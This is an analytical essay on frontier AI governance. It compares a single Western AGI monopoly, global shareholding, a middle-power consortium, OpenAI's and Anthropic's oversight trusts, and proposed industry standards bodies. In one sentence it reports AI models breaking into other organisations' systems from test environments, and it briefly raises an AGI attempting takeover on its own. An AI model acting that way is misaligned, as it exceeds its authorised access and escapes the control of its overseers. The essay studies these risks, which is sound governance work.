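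A project that absorbed every American and allied company would still have a monopoly only in the West. A worldwide monopoly would require all capable countries to shut down their own projects, and Nick Bostrom, in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, doubts that the political will exists. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare the idea with the 1946 American plans for international control of atomic energy and expect some of the same obstacles. They add that better algorithms will probably let others build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) on widely available hardware in the long run, so any monopoly may be temporary.

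### The case for a monopoly

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a merger would let developers who are afraid to slow down alone agree on a common pace. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. A month's pause then would yield much more safety research than a month's pause today, because AI systems would be doing the research themselves.

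Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the effect on the race with China much harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen the American lead, which the United States could then use to pause development. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had justified the merger to voters as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop halfway. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if the American talk of a race takes hold. If they are right, a Western merger could push China into racing.

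A single project would also be easier to guard in some ways. With several companies, a thief who wants a model's weights needs to break into only the weakest one, and a single project would probably get the US government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, and a very large one might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought concludes that merging would probably do more to stop weaker thieves, such as criminals, than China.

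### The case against it

The same merger would give whoever captured the project control of all the West's frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led allied project, acknowledges that the project would concentrate development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Several governments might formally share control of such a project, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a global project could become powerful compared with any single member state.

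Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, since they would otherwise lose business to rivals, while a monopolist can keep its best systems to itself. Forethought expects a single project to work more closely with the US government too, because the president's attention would no longer be divided among several companies.

A single project's mistakes and abuses would be harder to spot, because fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose them. Two companies separately made the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, so neither could assume that it alone knew about such flaws. If a single project had found the flaws, its government could have used them for spying for years, with little chance that a competitor would find them too.

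A monopoly could imitate some of this competition. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and barring the project from political lobbying and from investing in media companies. A stricter version would limit the project to the first and most expensive stage of training. But unlike companies that have to compete, a monopoly follows such rules only as long as someone enforces them.

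In 2024, Forethought's best guess was that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it called the question very unclear. Its later proposal for an international project was more favourable, mainly because allied governments would constrain the United States. The proposal's author has since become more doubtful, because Forethought now gives more weight to the chance that the intelligence explosion will be milder and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both would reduce the value of a pause, which is the main benefit a monopoly offers.

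### Selling shares to the world

In Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI under rules set by their home government, and investors everywhere can buy shares in them. Bostrom considers the model close to the status quo and uses it partly to argue against nationalisation. It works with several companies or with one favoured company, and he does not choose between the two.

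In the single-company version, "AGI Corp" is a listed American company. Governments could help it get a big lead by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips, and it could buy those competitors. The US government would promise not to nationalise it, and the company would put some of its data centres abroad to make seizing it harder. Foreign states, including rivals such as China, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country.

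A shareholder's voting power depends on the class of share. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some class C shares reserved for founders. Bostrom would ideally like the votes to be widely spread as well, but this structure doesn't guarantee that. If the company issued a million class A shares and a thousand class C shares, the class C holders would own 0.1% of the company and have half the votes. A country that owned 20% of that company, all in class A, would have about 10% of the votes.

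Shareholders would also decide less than members of the AGI project would. In an ordinary company, they elect the board and approve certain large transactions, while management decides what to build and when to release it. Bostrom expects AGI Corp's shareholders to care about more than profit, because its products would affect their lives so much. Some investors would have no vote. One reader of the paper recalled turning down a chance to invest early in Anthropic through a vehicle whose manager would have held the voting rights.

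Bostrom compares the fairness of the two models using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same share and 1 if one person has everything. Ownership of the world's stocks scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. So global shareholding is less unequal than American nationalisation, but still very unequal. A project owned equally by the people of Forethought's nine founding countries, about 9% of the world's population, would score about 0.91, about the same as stock ownership.

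Bostrom's best argument for shares over treaties is that American law protects property better. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and in 1946 it cut Britain off from the nuclear technology the two countries had developed together, despite a wartime agreement to continue their cooperation. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreigners, for property it takes. But compensation is a poor substitute for a say in how AGI develops, and the government may not need to take shares to shut foreigners out. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models without taking anyone's shares.

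Another reader objected that nothing in the model stops a company from trying to take over the world with its AGI, or an AGI from trying to do so on its own. Bostrom conceded that the model does not particularly address the second danger, but said the same is true of the other governance models. A member of the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute, disagreed, arguing that a halt to development before superintelligence would address it directly. That seems right, although a halt is an alternative to all the arrangements in this section.

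Bostrom replied to the concern about a company seizing power that the model has two veto points. The company can decline to build or deploy a dangerous system, and the host government can forbid it, whereas a government-run project has only one veto point. The second veto helps as long as the company and the government remain independent. But Bostrom also expects fast progress to require an unusually close relationship between them, perhaps with officials working inside the company. The closer they get, the less protection the second veto offers, and foreign shareholders have no veto to replace it.

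### A system built by middle powers

The United States and China could also face a third builder. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research initiative, proposes that "AI bridge powers" develop frontier models together. These countries have significant talent, data and compute but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. The blueprint leaves the membership open. Most of the infrastructure it mentions is in the European Union, but researchers from Canada and South Korea and a former scientific adviser to the Indian government also helped write it.

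By the blueprint's estimate, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. The costs are also rising quickly:

| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
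| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The EU has committed more than €20 billion and plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. That money would pay for about one leading cluster in 2028, and a frontier developer needs many training runs and experiments for each generation of models. The cost projections may also be too low. The blueprint notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

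Abecassis and colleagues answer that money isn't the only thing that matters, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. They also hope to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many might return, because it includes a Canadian who has worked in California for 20 years and has no plans to leave. The partnership would also need American chips, so the US government could hold it back by blocking their sale.

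Airbus and CERN are encouraging precedents up to a point. France, Germany, Spain and Britain built up Airbus partly because they did not want an American monopoly in airliners, and it now has most of the market. They did this without Boeing's cooperation or a ban on other manufacturers. However, the first Airbus flew in 1972, and the company did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. An AI partnership that took 30 years to catch up would probably be too late.

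CERN shows that many countries can share the cost of an expensive machine without merging their national laboratories. But it has never had to keep its main results secret, because particle physics is published openly. An AGI project with staff from dozens of countries would have to protect its model weights from spies, and Bostrom regards this as a formidable problem.

The partnership could still be a useful check without having the most capable model. Testing American and Chinese models properly requires researchers who know how to build similar ones, and the partnership would have them even if its own model were a year behind. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. They propose appointed leaders with operational autonomy, overseen by the member states, but they don't propose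 a voting rule. A partnership under pressure to catch up might also cut corners on safety and become another competitor in the race.

### Sharing access without sharing command

Countries could instead leave development with separate companies and share what those companies know and can do. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI, proposed a version of this in July 2026. Its Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

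In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China declare their compute, and the whole world temporarily pauses training. When training resumes, every frontier company has to publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. The companies keep the weights closed, because a secret project could use published weights to start an intelligence explosion, and terrorists could strip out the safeguards. No joint board runs the companies. If one country objects to another's research, the two "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

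Having several separate projects resembles what *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls polycentric control, in which several partly independent centres watch one another and each has its own means of acting. A court or regulator with access to a model as capable as the developer's could use it to look for hidden flaws in the developer's systems. *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that openness about training would make secret loyalties much harder to insert.

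But the same post calls the idea "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. Its author, who works at METR, which evaluates frontier models, expects something more limited, based on outside audits. Plan A largely avoids the problem by assuming that the United States acts in the world's best interests.

Access is also easy to withdraw. A hospital or foreign government that uses a model on an American company's server can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Nobody can take back a published algorithm, but it is of limited use to a country without the chips to run it. Sharing access would therefore make the other parties better informed, but most of them would still depend on the countries that own the compute.

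### When each arrangement is safer

For accidents, the comparison depends on how many mistakes the developers catch in one another's work. Let m be the chance that a single project makes a disastrous mistake that nobody catches. Suppose that n separate projects each make such a mistake with probability p, and that others catch a fraction c of these mistakes in time. If the probabilities are small, having several projects is safer when

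n·p·(1 − c) < m

Four projects that are each as careful as a single project would be lower the risk of accidents only if the others catch more than three quarters of each project's mistakes. If competition makes each project twice as likely to make a mistake, the others must catch more than seven eighths. They are unlikely to catch that many in models they have never seen. Without outside access to internal models, a well-run monopoly therefore probably protects better against accidents.

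The risk of a seizure of power depends more on how far ahead the leading developer is than on how many developers there are. Several developers with similar systems are a strong safeguard, because someone who takes control of one still faces the others. If one developer is two years ahead, the others may not be able to stop it. But a close competitor is also the strongest reason to skip a safety test, so the conditions that best prevent a takeover make accidents more likely.

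A joint monopoly is therefore safer if accidents are the main danger, a pause would give researchers time to fix the problem, no single government can use the project alone, and China is either a member or far behind. Forethought's project only partly prevents a single government from using it alone, because the United States could make ordinary decisions by itself.

Global shareholding does not change how many developers there are, so it has little direct effect on accidents. It is most useful if a foreign government would otherwise sabotage an American project or rush to build its own, and if that government trusts the United States to respect its shares. If middle powers can tolerate being second and use their expertise to inspect the leaders, building their own system is safer than leaving frontier AI development to two countries. Shared access works best where several countries have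 enough compute of their own to use what they learn.

Separate projects can also do some of their safety research together. Rendall and colleagues think this might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, because whoever builds superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it. Rivals have worked together on narrower problems before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure each other's underground nuclear explosions while both were still building nuclear weapons.

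## Trusts and foundations that govern single AI companies

If separate companies keep building frontier AI, outsiders can still gain some power inside each one through its founding documents. The most important is the certificate of incorporation, which specifies who elects the directors. Shareholders normally elect them, with votes in proportion to their shares. But a company can create a special share that earns no profits and lets its holder choose some or all of the directors. The directors hire and fire the chief executive, whose staff decide what to train and release, so the holder of the special share is at least two steps away from any decision about a model.

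OpenAI and Anthropic both have an arrangement of this kind, and both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he would run the company badly. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that worry into account.

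The legal form permits caution but does little to enforce it. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Outsiders harmed by a reckless release, such as a hospital, can't sue on this ground, so any enforcement on their behalf has to come from whoever chooses the directors.

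### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit's board had full control of OpenAI's for-profit business. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

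OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman. But nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's compute and held a licence to its technology. Many employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the crisis endangered the sale. If the directors had kept to their decision, they could have been left with a company that had almost no staff.

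It is less clear that this tested a safety veto. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) repeats reports that the board acted partly because of safety concerns. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that a breakdown in trust caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Either way, the board could not remove a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep.

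Gioino's article describes a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, that compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold pension fund holdings, and Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion within months. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had wanted to prevent.

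Fried argues that the guardians in both cases hurt investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. Two cases don't prove much, and a share price can fall for many reasons. Still, both boards made one dramatic decision and then depended on the people they had overruled to carry it out. A board that delayed a single release by a month would be asking far less of those people, and they might well comply.

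### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director of the company. The foundation owned about 26% of the shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft, so its control comes from special voting rights rather than from its shareholding.

The Foundation owes this position partly to the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, and OpenAI could not easily restructure over the objections of these two. The company had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

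The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, then set conditions for allowing the reorganisation. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI had one year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, had no seat on the company's board. It must also notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance, and it promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

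The committee can veto a release, which gives overseers much more direct control over the decision than the right to appoint directors does. Still, OpenAI can release a model unless the committee acts to stop it. The conditions also let the committee review how OpenAI develops models, but the strongest measure they specify is halting a release, which would do little about a model that OpenAI kept for its own use.

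The people involved are also less separate than the legal documents suggest. When the reorganisation took effect, three of the committee's four members were also directors of the company. The exception was its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Gioino reported in June 2026 that nearly every Foundation director still sat on both boards, so if the Foundation overruled the company's board, its directors would mostly be overruling themselves. Fried added that Altman had selected the current board and that its members were no more constrained than their predecessors in 2023.

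Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the conditions if those conditions made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Jennings and Bonta could refuse, but they will eventually leave office, and the agreement may have to last for decades.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust in 2023. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, and its power to choose directors grew in stages. Shares in the company began trading on 19 November 2026. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of stock:

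| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | The same matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
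| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

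Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested and lists AI safety first among the fields they are meant to know. The first group, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in that field, and only Shah remained from the original five. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke knows a great deal about running an institution under pressure, but he would probably need someone else to judge the quality of a model's safety tests.

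*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. A few days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could also block major decisions. Both can be true if the trust can block changes to the company's structure but not decisions about models. For example, loops found that nobody could convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent.

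### The seat that decides the majority

Anthropic's board has seven seats, of which the trust fills four and the founders' share normally determines the other three. In October the trust had filled only three of its seats, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust's appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats, one short of a majority. loops noted that the certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

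Even when every seat is filled, the trust's board majority depends on one director. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes a rule for one "designated" director among the trust's four. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes that director without cause, the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can withhold approval and send the question to an employee vote. Nasdaq normally requires independent oversight of nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

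The trust has four of the seven directors if the employees support its candidate, but only three, as many as the founders, if they reject the candidate. Mowshowitz summarizes the filing as saying that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and they could do so through this rule.

The rule gives a formal vote to the same kind of people who reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023. Anthropic's employees might vote against the trust if its directors held back a profitable model, because they own stock and would lose money. But many people who work at frontier companies want the option of slower development, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest. A trust that could win over the staff would be far stronger than OpenAI's old board was. If the staff opposed the trust, it would probably have lost even without the rule, and a vote would at least settle the dispute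 without employees threatening to resign en masse.

### Who can get rid of the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's legal designers, describes a safeguard for investors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic did not publish the exact terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

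Fried, by contrast, considers this "kill switch" the best part of the design. He argues that trustees who know investors can dismiss them will push for safety without going too far, and so will avoid another Ben & Jerry's. The threat of dismissal sensibly protects investors, but Fried expects it to make trustees back off from decisions that would cost investors a lot, and those are the decisions for which Anthropic most needs a trust.

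The stock-market listing changed who could use such a switch. Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't outvote the founders. The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly a tenth of the company between them, which brings their share of the vote to about 55%. If the trust's safeguard counts votes the same way, investors can no longer use it without the founders. That should make the trustees less afraid of investors and more dependent on the Amodeis and their co-founders.

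The founders' power ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company. It also weakens if they fall out, because the Class F share's votes are then cast in the same proportions as the public's. Class T has no expiry date. The trust could therefore eventually become the most powerful party at Anthropic, but perhaps only after the company has made its most dangerous decisions about AGI.

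### What the guardians are known to have stopped

Neither the trust nor OpenAI's committee is publicly known to have stopped a model's release. Citing confidentiality, Kolter declined in November 2025 to say whether his committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one. The trust's visible decisions are appointments, such as Narasimhan's in April 2026. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public that month, but presented this as the company's own decision.

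This silence could mean that managers drop risky plans early because they expect a veto, or that the committee approves whatever they bring. OpenAI could show which is closer to the truth, without revealing anything about the models themselves, by publishing each year how many releases the committee examined and how many it delayed or changed. A good test for Anthropic, suggested by Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

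The clearest intervention on record came from outside both companies, when the attorneys general helped persuade OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in charge. They had a legal power that OpenAI's staff and investors could not take away by threatening to leave.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has given outsiders a narrower power over many more decisions. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020, reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep individual posts on its social networks. The board's members have included a former prime minister of Denmark, a Nobel peace laureate and a former editor of the *Guardian*. Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the board's wider policy recommendations, but it can reject them.

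Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees who manage the money cannot remove board members over their rulings. This protects the board from a sudden funding cut after a decision Meta dislikes, but Meta still decides whether to add money when the trust runs low.

In 2021, its first full year of rulings, Meta's Oversight Board received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, overturning Meta's decision in 14 of them. The board picks cases that raise general problems, so a ruling can affect many similar posts, but it decides too few cases to correct most individual mistakes.

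Meta has generally obeyed the board's rulings on posts. By the board's count in late 2025, Meta had carried out, or made progress on, about three quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That count gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change that goes against Meta's interests. In 2023 the board ordered the removal of a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video but did not suspend the accounts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily.

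In 2024, after reviewing a case about an altered video of President Biden, Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company's policy on manipulated media as incoherent. In response, Meta agreed to label AI-generated content more widely. The board has no say over whether Meta trains or releases a model.

A similar board for a frontier developer could handle disputes about a chatbot's refusals or a customer's loss of access. It would be badly suited to decisions about releasing models, because a review that starts with a complaint usually comes after the harm.

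### Whom these bodies represent

Ordinary directors can also refuse to release a model or dismiss a chief executive, but shareholders can replace them for doing so. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation make at least some directors answerable to a body other than the shareholders, and OpenAI's committee adds a direct veto. These are worthwhile protections against a greedy investor, but they are weaker if a determined chief executive with loyal staff tries to misuse the company's AI to seize power.

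None of these bodies has to answer to the public. Anthropic's trustees choose one another, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A bank that depends on the cryptography discussed in December 2026 could not vote for a trustee, appeal to the safety committee or find out whether the trustees or the committee had discussed the matter. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have no constituency either, but users can bring them cases, anyone can submit comments and the board publishes its reasons. The attorneys general do answer to voters, but only in two states, and their conditions apply only to OpenAI.

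Anthropic could fix part of this without changing its share structure by letting outside organisations fill two of the trust's five seats. A national academy of sciences might fill one and a coalition of consumer groups the other. The trustees still could not block a release directly, but they would no longer choose all of their own successors.

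## A standards body for the whole industry

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee can each restrain only one company, so a competitor can still release the kind of model they hold back. A standards body could apply the same rules to every developer. Several AI executives want to copy the body that oversees American stockbrokers. That body is a self-regulatory organisation, which means the industry pays for it and it sets and enforces rules for its members under a public regulator.

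### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join it and pay fees based partly on the firm's revenue and number of brokers. A firm that dislikes FINRA's examiners cannot take its money to a more lenient body.

The examiners inspect firms regularly, and risky firms more often. They can demand emails, trading records and testimony. FINRA can fine or suspend a firm that breaks the rules, and it can ban individual brokers from the industry. In serious cases it can expel a firm, which usually ends the firm's business with the public.

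The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, hears appeals against penalties and can remove FINRA's officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use government power unsupervised. An AI standards body that could shut a company out of the US market would face the same objection.

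FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry ones. In their Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) mention a worry that this is not enough, because public governors can acquire conflicts of interest of their own. Even two layers of oversight can fail, as they did with Bernard Madoff, who had once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered his fraud before he confessed to his sons in December 2008.

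### Hassabis's proposal and the order that stalled

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan for a standards body on 14 July 2026, in a manifesto where he described AGI as "probably only a few short years away". The United States would lead the body and AI companies would pay for it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that it could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

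Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

The voluntary stage would give the testers time to learn, and the later condition would give the body a power like FINRA's to expel members. But someone would have to decide when the process worked well enough to become mandatory, and companies comfortable with the voluntary version would have a reason to keep delaying that decision. Losing market access is also a weak threat to a developer that doesn't need American customers. A Chinese company could publish its model's weights anyway, and an American one could keep an untested model for its own research.

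The White House was interested at first. Within three days of the manifesto, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. In August they were circulating a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

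The draft went no further. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's later reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Two companies helped to stop a plan they disliked, which suggests that it would be hard to move later from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory one.

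### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

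SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave testing to others. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports did not describe any enforcement powers. In mid-October, Austin still described the companies as building SAFA.

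李 reports that the working group did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving developers out would limit the safety benefit. In the earlier example, five developers who each had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model produced a 41% chance of at least one such release. If three of the five obeyed a panel of three independent reviewers, the risk would fall to about 21%, almost all of it from the other two.

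SAFA would also decide which models need evaluation, so its founders could write rules that suit themselves. Some people in the industry worry that the standards will keep out competitors, especially open-source developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were already unhappy that the government had kept its August framework private.

The list of possible leaders was politically broad, including Condoleezza Rice, a Republican former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. The working group had not yet approached everyone on it. One candidate for scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who was one of Anthropic's first trustees and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the federal testing centre. Christiano is well qualified, but if the same few experts advise the companies, the standards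 body and the government, all three will probably miss some of the same problems.

It is also unclear why the companies need a new organisation, since Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum with similar aims in July 2023. One person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body in response to public worry without solving the problem. SAFA's supporters want it to have more power to act than the forum, but they have not said what a member would lose by breaking a rule, so it is hard to see where that power would come from.

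### One White House commitment with two names

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The two names almost certainly refer to the same document, because both accounts describe the same meeting, signatories and four points. Trump signed an order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which may explain the second name.

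Under the agreement, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an external auditor should each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

Some of this responds directly to the summer's accidents. For example, companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

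Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves questions open.

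Its main advantage over SAFA is that Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it too. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a regulator, and probably accepted this agreement because it required much less of them.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA | White House commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | AI companies | AI companies | Each company, for its own controls and auditor |
| Is it compulsory? | Generally, for brokers who serve the public | Later, for release in the United States | Membership rules not settled | No |
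| Public supervisor | SEC | Government oversight | None planned | None named |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, loss of the US market | None announced | None |
| Status | In operation | Draft order on similar lines stalled | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

### Who pays the examiner

When an industry funds its own regulator, the obvious danger is capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Nguyen and colleagues compare the AI proposals with credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A US commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

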